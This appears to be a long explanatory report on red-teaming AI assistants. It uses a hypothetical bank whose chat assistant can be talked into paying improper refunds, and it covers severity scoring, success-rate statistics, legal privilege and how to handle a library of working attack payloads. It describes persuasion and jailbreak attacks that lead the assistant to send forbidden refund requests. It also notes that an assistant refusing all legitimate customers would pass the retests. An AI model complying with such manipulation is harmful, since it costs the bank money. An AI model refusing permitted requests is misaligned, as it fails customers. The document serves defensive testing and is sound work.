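Microsoft's severity table works well for some of the bank's findings. A flaw that lets a stranger see a customer's balance is Critical, while a rude poem is a content issue. But the table has no obvious place for the refund, because the attacker uses his own account and takes money from the bank without taking another customer's data or acting on their behalf. Microsoft wrote the table for its own products and reserves the right to classify anything it doesn't cover, so a bank that borrows it needs to add a row for attacks that take the bank's own money.

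The table also places extraction of the system instructions out of scope. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, takes such leaks more seriously because they could expose an organisation's strategy or proprietary methods. The Japan AI Safety Institute argues that even a flaw that causes no direct harm can make another attack possible. Either view can be right, depending on the system. A leak hardly matters if the bank's instructions contain only a request to be polite, but it would help an attacker if they list the conditions under which the assistant skips a check.

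OWASP's approach produces a number. Its AIVSS system, which OWASP had taken to version 0.8 by March 2026, starts from a score under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. It then adds an uplift for systems that can act on their own. The assessor rates ten characteristics, including autonomy, access to tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The uplift is

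(10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × a threat multiplier.

Suppose the refund flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, which is Medium. The assistant pays refunds without human approval and acts on ordinary language, so it gets 1 for each of those characteristics. It gets 0.5 for five others and 0 for the remaining three, for a sum of 4.5. With the threat multiplier at 1 and no allowance for mitigations, the uplift is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. The total is 7.8, which is High.

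The uplift is sensible in principle, because a flaw does more damage in a system that can spend money than in one that can only talk. The arithmetic is less convincing, because on the same assistant a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0 gains 3.6 points, while a severe one with a score of 9.0 gains only 0.45. OWASP says the uplift can considerably change the order in which a client should repair flaws. If an assessor gives the assistant the same ten ratings for every finding, however, the formula pushes the scores closer together without changing their order.

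OWASP warns against averaging the scores or reading much into a difference of a few tenths, because the scores rank findings but don't measure how far apart they are. This is good advice, although the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that also only show order. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method that produces an action instead of a score. That may suit the bank better, since the head of payments has to decide whether to keep the refund tool running.

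Ratings made for ordinary software have other problems when applied to language-model systems. CVSS measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, so it is of little use for rating an assistant that gives worse answers to customers with foreign names. It also has no field for recording that an attack succeeds 14% of the time. HackerOne complains that existing catalogues of software weaknesses don't capture the context when an attack passes from a prompt through a chain of tools. The name of an attack doesn't indicate its severity either, since 0DIN rates prompt injection anywhere from Low to High.

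According to Help Net Security, OWASP warns buyers, in its criteria for vendors, about scores whose calculation is not explained. In any scoring system, a short written reason beside the score avoids this problem and lets a reader who disagrees see which part to dispute. For the refund, it might read: "High, because any customer can attempt this from the chat window, about one attempt in seven succeeds, and each success costs the bank up to £100."

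### What seven successes in 50 attempts show

Seven successes in 50 attempts is 14%, but that is only an estimate of how often the payload works against this version of the assistant. The true rate could be a good deal higher or lower, and another 50 attempts might produce four successes or eleven.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the attack's success rate. The simplest textbook method adds and subtracts a margin from the observed rate, which here gives about 4% to 24%. This method is unreliable when successes are rare. If all 50 attempts fail, the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the attack can never work.

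The Wilson interval avoids this. Let *n* be the number of attempts, *r* the observed success rate, and *z* = 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. The limits are

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *r* = 0.14 and *n* = 50, the middle of the interval is 16.6% and the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 7% to 26%. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

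At the upper end of the interval, 26%, a thief needs about four attempts for each refund, and at the lower end, 7%, about 14. Either takes little effort, so the bank has no reason to delay the repair while the testers narrow the interval.

The interval assumes that the testers did not choose the 50 attempts after seeing the results. The bank's testers run 120 cases 20 times each and pay most attention to the cases with the highest success rates. Some of those rates will be high partly by luck, so they will tend to overstate how often the attacks work. The testers should therefore estimate the rate from 50 new attempts and leave out the first 20.

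### What a clean retest lets the bank claim

After the engineers change the system instructions, the testers run the same payload another 50 times, and it fails every time. These runs alone are not enough to mark the finding as "fixed".

A payload that still works 5.8% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.942^50) of failing all 50 attempts in the retest, so the bank cannot rule out any lower rate with 95% confidence. The 5.8% is a one-sided limit, which suits the bank because it only needs to know how high the success rate could still be. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is about 7.1%, so the report should name the method it uses.

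At a 5.8% success rate, a thief would need about 17 attempts for each refund, up from seven. That would still not deter someone willing to spend an afternoon on it.

The bank can fairly claim that the change helped. If it had made no difference, the seven successes would have been equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 attempts, and all seven would have fallen in the first 50 only about 0.6% of the time. This assumes that nothing else changed between the two tests, which is another reason to record the version and settings. An accurate statement would be, "After the change, this payload succeeded in none of 50 attempts on the version tested. The true rate could still be as high as 5.8%." To lower that limit to 1%, the testers would need 299 attempts with no successes, by the same reasoning they used to plan the test.

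TAIRC warns that fixing one example does not prove that the wider class of failure is gone, so the testers could write ten new versions of the attack and run each one 50 times. If all 500 attempts failed, the upper limit on the average success rate across those ten versions would be about 0.6%. One of them could still succeed more often than that, and an untested version might succeed every time.

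The testers should also report both how many forbidden requests reach the refund tool in the retest and how many of those it pays. Under the bank's rules, an attack succeeds when the tool receives a forbidden request. If the engineers make the tool check the purchase date but don't change the assistant, the assistant may still send a forbidden request in 14% of attempts. The measured success rate would then stay the same, even though the tool would refuse to pay. Ordinary software tests can show whether the date check works, and the bank no longer has to rely on the model's judgement for it.

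Finally, the testers should send some legitimate refund requests, because an assistant that refuses everyone would pass every retest described so far. NeuralTrust reports that OWASP's Manual includes the false-positive rate among its measures. For the bank, this would be the share of legitimate customers whom the repaired assistant turns away.

### How much of the conversation to include

Clients and testers often disagree about whether a report should contain complete transcripts. The engineer needs them to see which retrieved passage preceded the mistake, and a security team that doubts a finding can use them to check it. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks testers to include the actual attack inputs and the system's responses.

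The report needs strict security because a full transcript gives the next attacker working instructions. The transcript may also contain a customer's details, the client's confidential instructions or a password the assistant should not have revealed. If the testers were looking for abusive replies, everyone who opens the file has to read them. Once people start emailing the PDF and pasting findings into a ticketing system that 400 employees can search, the security team can lose track of who has the report within a month.

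Many companies let an AI tool summarise their tickets or suggest fixes, and the tool may follow instructions in a payload it finds there. The ticket should therefore contain the finding number and a description, and the payload should stay somewhere automated tools do not search.

TAIRC suggests restricted annexes, controlled repositories and sanitised examples, and notes that the summary and the evidence can have different access rules. For the refund finding, the main report would include the class of attack, its effect, the counts and the severity. The 50 conversations would go in a restricted annex that records who opens them, with a short list of permitted readers and a deletion date.

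The report can also include a hash of the annex, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. If anyone changes even one letter of the file, the hash will almost certainly change too, so an auditor can later confirm that the annex is the one the testers delivered. However, a hash is a poor way to hide something short, such as a British account number. These numbers have eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match.

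A sanitised transcript is a copy with the dangerous parts removed. The tester replaces a customer's name with "[customer A]", a password with "[password]", and a paragraph of abuse with a one-line description. The order of messages, the tool requests and the amounts should stay, because they show how the attack worked. A tester can easily remove too much. If "[persuasive text]" replaces the one sentence that made the assistant comply, the developer learns only that persuasion worked.

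It is sensible to give the original to the two or three people making the repair and the sanitised copy to everyone else. Repairing one flaw requires only the payloads for that flaw, so whether the bank should receive the testers' whole payload library is a separate question. The bank should also ask where the testers process the originals. Help Net Security notes that buyers should expect a specific answer on whether outside model providers receive their data. A tester who pastes transcripts into a chatbot to draft the report has sent details of the bank's weaknesses to another company.

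### Testing through lawyers

Some companies have their lawyers commission the test. An opponent in a lawsuit could use a red-team report to show that the company knew about a flaw and, if the company fixed it late or never, that it did not do enough. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold from an opponent confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to give or obtain legal advice.

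Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, explain how a red-team test might qualify for legal privilege. All three worked at a law firm that advises on AI. They say an outside lawyer should hire and direct the testers, the engagement letter should state that the work will help the lawyer give legal advice, and the report should connect its findings to particular legal risks. They think privilege would probably apply under those conditions, but don't guarantee it. When they wrote, President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force and no court had ruled directly on AI red teaming.

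The nearest precedents concern reports on data breaches. After hackers stole customer data from the retailer Target, the company ran one investigation for business purposes and a separate one led by its outside lawyers. A court accepted that the lawyers' investigation was privileged. Eichen and colleagues recommend the same separation for AI testing, with a different testing firm for each part.

Other companies have been less successful. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a report on its 2019 breach by the security firm Mandiant, although a law firm had directed the work. Capital One had claimed a related protection for documents prepared for litigation. But it already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same services, and the court concluded that Capital One would have wanted a similar report even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. In 2021, a federal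 court in Washington, DC, rejected a claim by the law firm Clark Hill that its breach report came from a separate investigation for legal purposes. The report contained pages of advice on improving security, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

The Clark Hill decision shows why privilege can slow repair. The more a report helps engineers, the more it looks like an ordinary business document, which weakens the claim to privilege. Eichen and colleagues advise companies to share the report with as few people as possible, and only with those whose duties require access. Fixing the refund flaw may involve the payments team, the people who maintain the search component, and whoever reruns the attack after each update. If every new reader needs a lawyer's approval, a one-day repair can take two weeks. Disclosing part of the results can also lose protection for the rest, so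 the lawyers may object to releasing the auditor's version or the public summary.

Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it, so the company may get less protection than it expects. Eichen and colleagues point out that an opponent can still question employees about what the system did, even if those employees learned it only from the privileged report.

The bank would have a weak claim to legal privilege, because its rules of engagement begin with a business decision about refunds, which is strong evidence that the test had a business purpose. English law, which would probably apply to a British bank, is no more generous. It generally protects an outside expert's report only if the main purpose was to prepare for litigation that had begun or that the client reasonably expected. The bank should assume that a judge may read the findings, and ask the testers to write them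 factually, without phrases such as "catastrophic negligence" that they could not defend.

A separate test directed by a lawyer makes more sense for a legal question, such as whether the assistant's treatment of customers with foreign names breaks discrimination law. Even then, the contract should let the testers phone the security team directly about an urgent flaw, and the lawyers can review the written report afterwards. Waiting for their review would give attackers more time to exploit the flaw, and if the flaw has exposed personal data, the 72-hour limit for telling the regulator may already be running.

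## What clients gain and risk from a payload library

By the end of the bank's test, the testers have a file of 100 payloads that each worked at least once. Most are variants of about a dozen attacks. For example, some reword the persuasion that produced the improper refund or spread it over more messages. Each entry has a label, a success rate and the version of the assistant it worked on. The testers pick 60 at random for the bank and keep the other 40. The bank, or anyone who stole its 60 payloads, could start using them the same week.

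### Rerunning old attacks

With a library, an engineer who doubts a finding can reproduce it that afternoon, or a year later, without calling the tester.

The bigger benefit comes when the bank changes something, because a new tool or a rewritten policy can reopen an old weakness. According to NeuralTrust, this is why OWASP's 2026 Manual turns confirmed attacks into regression tests. Suppose an engineer at the bank edits the system instructions. The software that checks each new version starts a copy of the edited assistant and sends it each of the 60 payloads 20 times, starting each conversation with an empty memory. It then counts the forbidden requests that reach the stub that replaces the refund tool. If there are too many, the edit does not go live. The 1,200 conversations would cost about £36 at the prices the bank assumed for its test.

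The bank has to decide how many successful attacks should stop a release. Even if the engineers have cut each payload's success rate to 1 in 1,000, there is about a 70% chance of at least one success in 1,200 conversations. Allowing none would therefore block most harmless edits, and the engineers would soon look for ways round the rule. Stopping the release at five successes would block a harmless edit less than 1% of the time. The bank should also run the library on a schedule, because the provider can change the model even when the bank has changed nothing.

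OpenAI has used its red-teamers' prompts in a similar way. Ahmad and colleagues explain that, for the image generator DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 write a larger set of prompts based on them. It then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator refused rule-breaking requests or rewrote them adequately. Such tests are quicker and cheaper to repeat than human testing. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that findings lose relevance as systems change, so the bank can't rely on the same 60 payloads indefinitely.

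### Detection rules and comparisons between suppliers

NeuralTrust reports that the Manual also has defenders use successful attacks in their monitoring rules. The bank's security team could write a rule that raises an alert when a customer keeps rewording a refund request that the assistant has refused. Replaying the library would show how many of the payloads trigger the rule, but the team should also test it on genuine conversations. If it catches 54 of the 60 payloads but flags 1% of 10,000 genuine daily conversations, staff will get 100 false alarms a day. A rule that checks the refund tool's log for forbidden requests would probably do better, because it doesn't depend on the customer's wording.

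A bank considering a new model provider can run the same payloads against each candidate, but the comparison is biased against the current model. All 60 payloads are in the file because they worked on that model. If only 20 work on a rival, the rival appears three times as safe, but nobody has looked for payloads that work on the rival and fail on the current model. A fair comparison would require testers to spend equal time attacking both.

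Clients can also judge a testing firm by its library. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's criteria for choosing a firm count it as a major warning sign when the firm passes off a stock jailbreak library as original work, and as a good sign when its custom tests produce new findings. (A jailbreak is a payload that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) OWASP's own summary, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, contrasts meaningful testing with superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings.

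Old payloads are still worth running, but the client may pay a specialist's rates for payloads it could download for free and learn nothing about its own refund tool. In its comments on the OWASP criteria, the German testing firm usd (2026) says that automated tools do valuable groundwork but cannot yet replace creative attacks by experienced people who understand the context. usd sells this kind of expert testing, but its claim is plausible here because a stock library is unlikely to contain an attack based on the bank's 30-day refund rule. The bank can ask its testing firm which entries it wrote for this assistant, then search public collections for a sample of those entries.

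### Leaks and insiders

One leaked copy can be enough to give criminals a testing tool. Shellter makes software that hides other programs from antivirus products, and sells it to professional testers at vetted companies. It released version 11.0 of its Elite edition on 16 April 2025. By the end of that month, criminals were using a copy to spread data-stealing programs, according to SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks*. Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* dated the misuse from licence data. Somebody was also selling the software on a hacking forum.

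Shellter said its vetting had prevented any such incident since February 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries*. The misused copy came from a company that had recently bought licences. SecurityWeek's article describes the copy both as leaked by that company and as stolen from it, so it is unclear whether an employee was responsible. Shellter could not identify the customer until Elastic published its findings and supplied samples, several months after the misuse began.

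A bank employee who sees in the library that an attack earns £100 about once in seven attempts could try it that evening from a personal account, without needing a hacking forum. Text is also harder to control than software. The stolen copy of Shellter had an expiry date in its licence, but an employee can photograph 60 paragraphs of English with a phone, and the text will have no expiry date. The makers of Cobalt Strike, another testing tool popular with criminals, say that a police operation helped cut the number of copies seen in the wild by 80%. A similar operation would probably not work against a few paragraphs of text.

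### Other companies' systems and secrets

Some of the bank's payloads depend on its documents and would be useless elsewhere. Others exploit the general behaviour of the model, which many other companies' assistants may also use. Researchers have shown that some payloads built for one model also work on models from other developers, though the success rate varies widely with the payload and the model. NeuralTrust says its technique, which appears in the Manual's appendix, has documented uses against several leading models.

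A leak from the bank could therefore harm companies that had no say in how it stored the file. The bank cannot easily find out which companies, because trying a payload on another bank's assistant would require that bank's permission. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known can speed up its misuse, and they recommend strict access rules and responsible disclosure.

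Payloads can also reveal other clients' secrets. Testing firms reuse their work, and the bank benefits from attacks the firm has refined on earlier assistants. But a payload written for an insurer may contain the name of an internal tool or a confidential instruction about which claims skip review. If it reaches the bank unedited, the bank learns about a weakness the insurer may not have fixed. Removing names may not be enough, because the request can still reveal the rule it is meant to evade. A firm that exposes the insurer's secrets to the bank will probably expose the bank's secrets to its next client too. Help Net Security notes that buyers should ask how a firm isolates sensitive prompts and how long it keeps them.

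Some payloads contain abuse because the tester wanted to see whether the assistant would continue it. The testers agreed to read such text, but the engineers who open failed regression tests did not, so the pipeline should show only a reference number and a short description, as the bank's tickets do. There is also no need to store the assistant's harmful replies in the library, since engineers can rerun an attack with the input alone.

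### Payloads in training data

Model developers may train a later model on text that contains the payloads if somebody posts the library on a public website, or if the bank sends the payloads through an account whose terms let the provider train on customer conversations. The later model might learn to refuse those 60 inputs but still comply with reworded versions. The bank's regression tests would then pass even though the model was still vulnerable. If the training text included the replies from successful attacks, the model might instead learn to comply with the payloads.

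Outsiders can seldom tell whether this has happened, because developers rarely publish their full training data. Some benchmark writers, who have the same problem, put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. The bank could do the same with its library, but the string helps only if developers look for it and nobody has deleted it.

### The theft of FireEye's tools

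In December 2020 the security company FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its red team used to test customers. The tools ranged from simple scripts to entire attack frameworks. FireEye did not know whether the attacker meant to use them or publish them, so the same day it released more than 300 countermeasures, according to its chief executive, Kevin Mandia (SiliconANGLE, 2020). Most were rules that let security products recognise the tools. FireEye also listed the known software flaws that organisations should patch to make the tools less effective.

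FireEye did not think the theft would greatly advance the attacker's abilities. Many of the tools were already public, and none used a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Neither FireEye nor CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, knew of any malicious use (*Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools*, 2020). Both statements date from 8 December, when defenders had had little time to notice any, so they are better evidence of what the collection contained than of what the thief did later.

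Other thefts have ended much worse. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye's Red Team Tools* contrasts the FireEye theft with the hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency. Those tools included serious, previously secret exploits, which attackers used in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017. Microsoft had patched the main flaw two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed the patch.

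The bank's library probably has entries of both kinds. A stock jailbreak resembles FireEye's tools, because attackers would learn little from a leak that they could not already find. An unpublished payload that works on a widely used model is closer to the agency's exploits.

### Whether public exploit code leads to more attacks

Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and researchers often publish it to demonstrate the flaw. Security professionals have argued for decades about whether publishing it helps attackers, and they now have a lot of data on the question.

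The strongest case against publication comes from Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*. For that report, the Cyentia Institute analysed almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and records from nearly 500 organisations. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore used about 20% of the flaws with public code and under 3% of the others. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average.

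Kenna, which sells software for prioritising repairs, examined whether exploit code published before a patch helps defenders. It found that organisations repaired flaws about ten days more slowly, on average, when the code came before the patch, and that detection rules also took longer to appear. It concluded that publication helps attackers more than defenders. But the data are observational and do not separate the effect of publication from other explanations. Researchers and criminals both prefer to work on popular software, which would produce some of the same pattern, and somebody may publish code before a patch because criminals are already using the flaw. Kenna itself calls the relationship between exploit code and attacks "fairly loose".

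More recent evidence is less alarming. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used this as a natural experiment. The firms disclosed many more flaws in their own products than before. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have access. The number that attackers used within three months of disclosure did not measurably change, staying at about 6.5 a month.

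Mosk's counts are so small that they rule out only a doubling of attacks, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. The study also concerns a wave of new disclosures, and it did not randomly assign which flaws had public code. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks rise in proportion to the amount of exploit code. Mosk would expect this pattern if attackers had limited capacity and chose the flaws with the best return.

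If attackers choose attacks by their return, how testers package an attack may matter. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared attacks recorded by the security company Symantec with a public archive of demonstration exploits and a list of the flaws in exploit kits, which are ready-made sets of attacks sold on the black market. The archive was an unreliable guide to which flaws attackers used, but attackers did use the flaws in the kits. The bank's library is more like a kit than an archive because it has labels, working inputs and measured success rates, so a thief would not have to work out which attack gave the best return.

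### Where the analogy with software fails

In ordinary software, defenders who learn of an attack usually have to install a patch before someone uses the attack against them. This can take a long time. Kenna found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and around 900 days for Linux and SAP software. But once an organisation has installed a working patch, exploit code for that flaw no longer works against it.

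A weakness in a language model may have no complete patch. Engineers usually cannot find a faulty line of code and correct it, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. The provider can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may block the known wording of an attack and miss a similar one. If anyone can download the model, old copies will stay vulnerable for as long as people run them.

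FireEye's other remedy, publishing detection rules, is also hard to copy for attacks written in plain English. FireEye could publish its rules without giving away the tools because a rule can recognise a program from a few patterns in its file. A rule that recognises a paragraph of text may have to quote much of it, and a thief can rewrite the paragraph in a minute to evade the rule.

The bank is in some respects better off than a software maker. Its customers have nothing to install, so a repair to the assistant protects them all at once. The bank can also make some repairs outside the model, such as the date check in the refund tool, and it would be sensible to finish those before circulating the library. It has no such repair for a payload that gets the model to write abuse, because the text itself is the harm.

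### Payloads that are already public

Many testers think this caution is misplaced, because attackers already have plenty of payloads. PyRIT, Microsoft's free tool for automating attacks on AI systems, supports libraries of ready-made attack patterns. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* says these libraries reduce the need for specialist expertise. OWASP's *AI Exchange* lists other open-source tools, including Garak and Promptfoo. A thief can download these tools and needs only one attack that works, while the bank needs to run hundreds of attacks after every change. If its testers withhold payloads that anybody can find, the bank has to pay somebody to collect them again.

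Payloads may not stay secret for long anyway. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 75,807 software flaws, 3,164 of which had public exploit code. The median time before the code appeared was two days, but a minority took much longer, which raised the mean to 91. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for payloads, but several people attacking the same popular model could easily find the same trick.

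This argument is convincing for payloads that really are public, and a testing firm that withholds them is mostly protecting its fees. It is weaker for the rest of the library, because providers have had time to block a payload that has been public for months, whereas an unpublished one may still work everywhere. Even a collection of public payloads becomes sensitive once testers have marked which ones work on the bank's assistant. A thief with the marked list could succeed within a few attempts, instead of trying thousands of free payloads one by one and risking the bank noticing.

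### Fixes fitted to a known list

A library can also mislead its owner even if it never leaks. The bank's engineers receive their 60 payloads and try in good faith to make every one fail. They add a filter for phrases that many of the payloads share, and put some examples in the system instructions. They then run each payload 20 times, and none of them works. The testers next run the 40 variants they kept back, also 20 times each, and nine of them work at least once.

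| Payloads | Worked before the fix | Worked after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 60 delivered to the bank | 60 | 0 |
| 40 withheld by the testers | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |

The fix helped, since it stopped 31 attacks the engineers had never seen. But if they had reported only that the assistant now blocks "all 60 known attacks", the head of payments would not have known that more than a fifth of similar attacks still worked.

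The testers divided the 100 payloads at random, so the two groups should have been about equally hard to stop. If the fix had worked equally well on both, all nine survivors would have come from the withheld 40 only about once in 7,000 times. The engineers had probably fitted the fix to the 60 payloads they had seen. If the testers had withheld the 40 hardest payloads, nobody could have told whether the engineers had overfitted the fix or the withheld payloads were just harder to stop.

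The 22.5% comes from only 40 variants, so the true share for attacks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. The same few testers also wrote all 100 payloads and may share habits that a thief does not have, so the assistant could do worse against a thief than it did in the tests.

A client that insists on receiving all 100 payloads gets more regression tests but loses this check, unless it withholds some from the engineers who make the repairs. The engineers will also need to see the nine survivors to work out why they succeed. Those nine then become part of the known list, so somebody has to write new payloads before the next retest.

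## How to share a payload library

A year after the first test, the bank hires the same firm for a larger one. The firm finds 240 payloads that each worked on the assistant at least once. The bank wants all of them for its regression tests, but the firm is reluctant to share any that would also work on other companies' assistants. They can settle most of this disagreement by deciding about each payload separately.

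There is little published guidance on sharing payloads. Under OWASP's criteria for choosing a testing firm, buyers should ask about access controls, and tools that clients can host themselves are important in sensitive environments, according to Help Net Security. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that security teams put on documents to show how widely sensitive information may be shared. Neither specifies which payloads a tester should hand over, and no recognised standard appears to. The bank and the firm therefore have to design most of the handover themselves.

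### Eight steps

1. The firm makes an inventory. Each payload gets a reference number, its source, the version of the assistant it worked on, and its numbers of attempts and successes.
2. The firm removes other clients' data.
3. The firm classifies each payload by asking whether it is public, specific to the bank, transferable, harmful in itself or still unfixed.
4. The bank and the firm choose a form of access for each class, from a written description to the raw text.
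5. They sign the terms before anyone sends a file.
6. The firm delivers an encrypted archive and gives the password by telephone. Encryption also keeps the bank's email scanners and AI tools from reading the payloads on the way.
7. Both sides record who received which version. The recipient calculates the file's hash, and the firm compares it with its own.
8. Each entry expires on a set date unless the two sides agree to renew it.

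The second step takes more than deleting names, because the firm adapted some of the 240 payloads from attacks on other clients' confidential rules. The firm can give each edited payload to a colleague who never worked for the original client and ask what it suggests about that company. If the colleague can work out the client's rule, the firm should rewrite the payload around one of the bank's own rules or leave it out.

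When an entry expires, the bank deletes it unless somebody has asked the classification questions again and found a reason to keep it. The payload itself can still work after that date. A payload that has failed for a year may still be worth keeping for regression tests, but keeping one aimed at a feature the bank has removed adds risk with no benefit.

### Classifying each payload

| Question | How the firm finds out | What a "yes" means |
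|---|---|---|
| Is it already public? | Searches for the text and records where and when it found it | Deliver the text |
| Is it specific to this client? | Replaces the bank's details and sees whether the payload stops working | Deliver the text to the bank alone |
| Is it transferable? | Tries it on a different assistant that the firm has permission to attack | Withhold the text and offer retests |
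| Is it harmful in itself? | Asks whether the text would be abusive or dangerous even if no system answered it | Give a description only |
| Is it unfixed? | Runs it against the current version | Give it only to the people making the repair until the repair is live |

Some payloads get more than one "yes". If a payload is both public and transferable, the bank should usually have it, because attackers already do. If the text is harmful in itself, that should outweigh every other answer. An unfixed flaw delays wider delivery but doesn't change the form in which the payload is eventually delivered.

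"Public" should be defined strictly. A payload on an open website is public, but one that circulates in a private chat group of 50 people is not, even if the tester belongs to the group. The firm finds 150 of its 240 payloads on open websites, which leaves 90 that are not public.

To find out which of the 90 payloads transfer, the firm builds a plain assistant for an imaginary shoe shop. The assistant uses the same provider's model, with the provider's permission. The firm replaces the bank's details in each payload with the shop's, and 30 payloads still work. The other 60 depend on something particular to the bank, such as the wording of its 30-day refund rule.

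The failures are weaker evidence than the successes. If a payload fails in all 20 attempts against the shoe shop, its true success rate there could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failures without a success. Running all 90 payloads 59 times each takes 5,310 conversations and costs about £159 at the prices the bank assumed for its first test, so the firm has little reason to stop at 20. The results would still cover only one model. If the provider refuses permission for the experiment, the firm should assume that a payload transfers unless it clearly depends on one of the bank's own rules or tools.

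### Forms of access

| Form | What the client can verify | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | That the firm tested each class of attack and reported a result | Where the assistant is weak, but not how to attack it |
| Sanitised samples | How an attack works, though not how often | The method, which a skilled attacker could rebuild |
| Tests run by the tester on request | Whether a change reduced the success rate | The text, if the client's logs record it |
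| Hosted test service | The success rate after every change, without waiting for the tester | The client's results, and a working attack tool if someone steals a login |
| Raw files | Everything, including the tester's own counts | Every payload, to anyone who copies the file |

A sanitised sample is useful for training staff and nearly useless for regression tests, which need the exact words.

Tests on request are cheap but slow. Running 30 payloads 20 times each takes 600 conversations, which cost about £18. If the bank changes its assistant every week, it would pay less than £1,000 a year for these tests. The delay matters more, because if a firm needs two days to schedule and check each run, the bank would lose two of the five working days before every release.

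A hosted service removes the delay. The bank's engineers start a test, the service sends the payloads to the test copy of the assistant, and the engineers see a count for each reference number. The firm should set the service to connect only to that copy, since otherwise someone with a stolen login could use it to attack anyone. If the bank hosts the service itself, its results stay on its own systems, but the payloads are there too, and a determined administrator could probably extract them.

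Both methods have an easily overlooked weakness. A test has to send the payload to the assistant, which leaves a copy in the bank's logs. Those logs already contain all 240 payloads from the original test, and each retest adds another copy. The provider may have copies as well. If every engineer at the bank can read the logs, the firm is withholding only the labels and success rates.

The bank should therefore send the logs of withheld payloads to a store that only the duty manager can open, and delete the old ones once it has closed the findings. It can still check the firm's count against the stub's log of forbidden requests, which doesn't need to include the conversations.

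### Dividing the 240 payloads

| Group | Number | What the bank receives |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 150 | The text, with the results in a separate file |
| Specific to the bank | 60 | The text and results, for named staff |
| Also work on the provider's model | 30 | The class, effect and success rate of each, with retests run by the firm |

The results for the public payloads go in a separate file because they show which of these attacks work on this assistant. Engineers who maintain the test software need the payload text and reference numbers but not the success rates, which can stay with the security team.

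The bank gets the text of 210 payloads, or 87.5% of the library, but the 30 withheld may include some of the most valuable ones. If a repair depends on the exact wording of a withheld payload, the firm can show it to one or two of the bank's engineers on a screen and leave no copy. The contract should also cover the possibility that the firm goes out of business. Software buyers sometimes have a third party hold the source code and release it if the supplier closes, and the same arrangement would work for the encrypted text of the 30 payloads.

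The 30 withheld payloads cannot also be used to check for overfitted repairs, because the firm did not choose them at random. For that check, the bank's security team could pick 15 of the 60 specific payloads at random and keep them from the engineers until the repair is finished.

Another client might reasonably divide the payloads differently. If the provider repairs its model after hearing about the 30 withheld payloads, or somebody else publishes them, there is much less reason to withhold the text. A company that changes its assistant several times a day would probably need a hosted service for those 30. A small firm with no secure storage might be better off with descriptions and tests on request, even for attacks on its own rules. The strongest reason to show engineers the text of a withheld payload is that it exposes customers' data and they have failed to repair the flaw from its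 description. The client's payment is a weaker reason, because the other companies at risk had no part in the contract.

### How one testing laboratory does it

Independent laboratories that compare security products also have to decide what to do with their attack inputs. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for testing products that filter the inputs and outputs of language models. Eighteen products are under consideration. The laboratory wrote the plan to comply with a standard from AMTSO, an association that sets rules for testing anti-malware products.

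The plan gives the objectives of 32 scenarios. Twenty-four concern threats, and the other eight are harmless requests that resemble attacks. Readers have to contact the laboratory for further details. The plan's section on distributing test data covers reports and results but does not mention the inputs. Each vendor gets its own scorecard and has two weeks to dispute it. If the testers find a previously unknown flaw, they tell the affected vendor privately and allow time to fix it before disclosing it publicly.

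In the bank's terms, this combines descriptions with tests run by the tester. It suits a laboratory that compares rival products, because a vendor with the inputs could tune its filter to block them and make its product look better than it is. SecureIQLab also isolates each vendor's test environment, partly to prevent "shared learning effects". The laboratory may still have to reveal some inputs during disputes, because a vendor can hardly submit evidence against a result without learning something about the input.

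One laboratory's plan is not enough to show what the industry does, and its reasons for secrecy only partly apply to the bank. The bank's testers are not ranking rivals, and the bank has to fix what they find. They still have reason to hold back a sample of the 60 attacks on the bank's own rules for the retest, but no reason to withhold them all.

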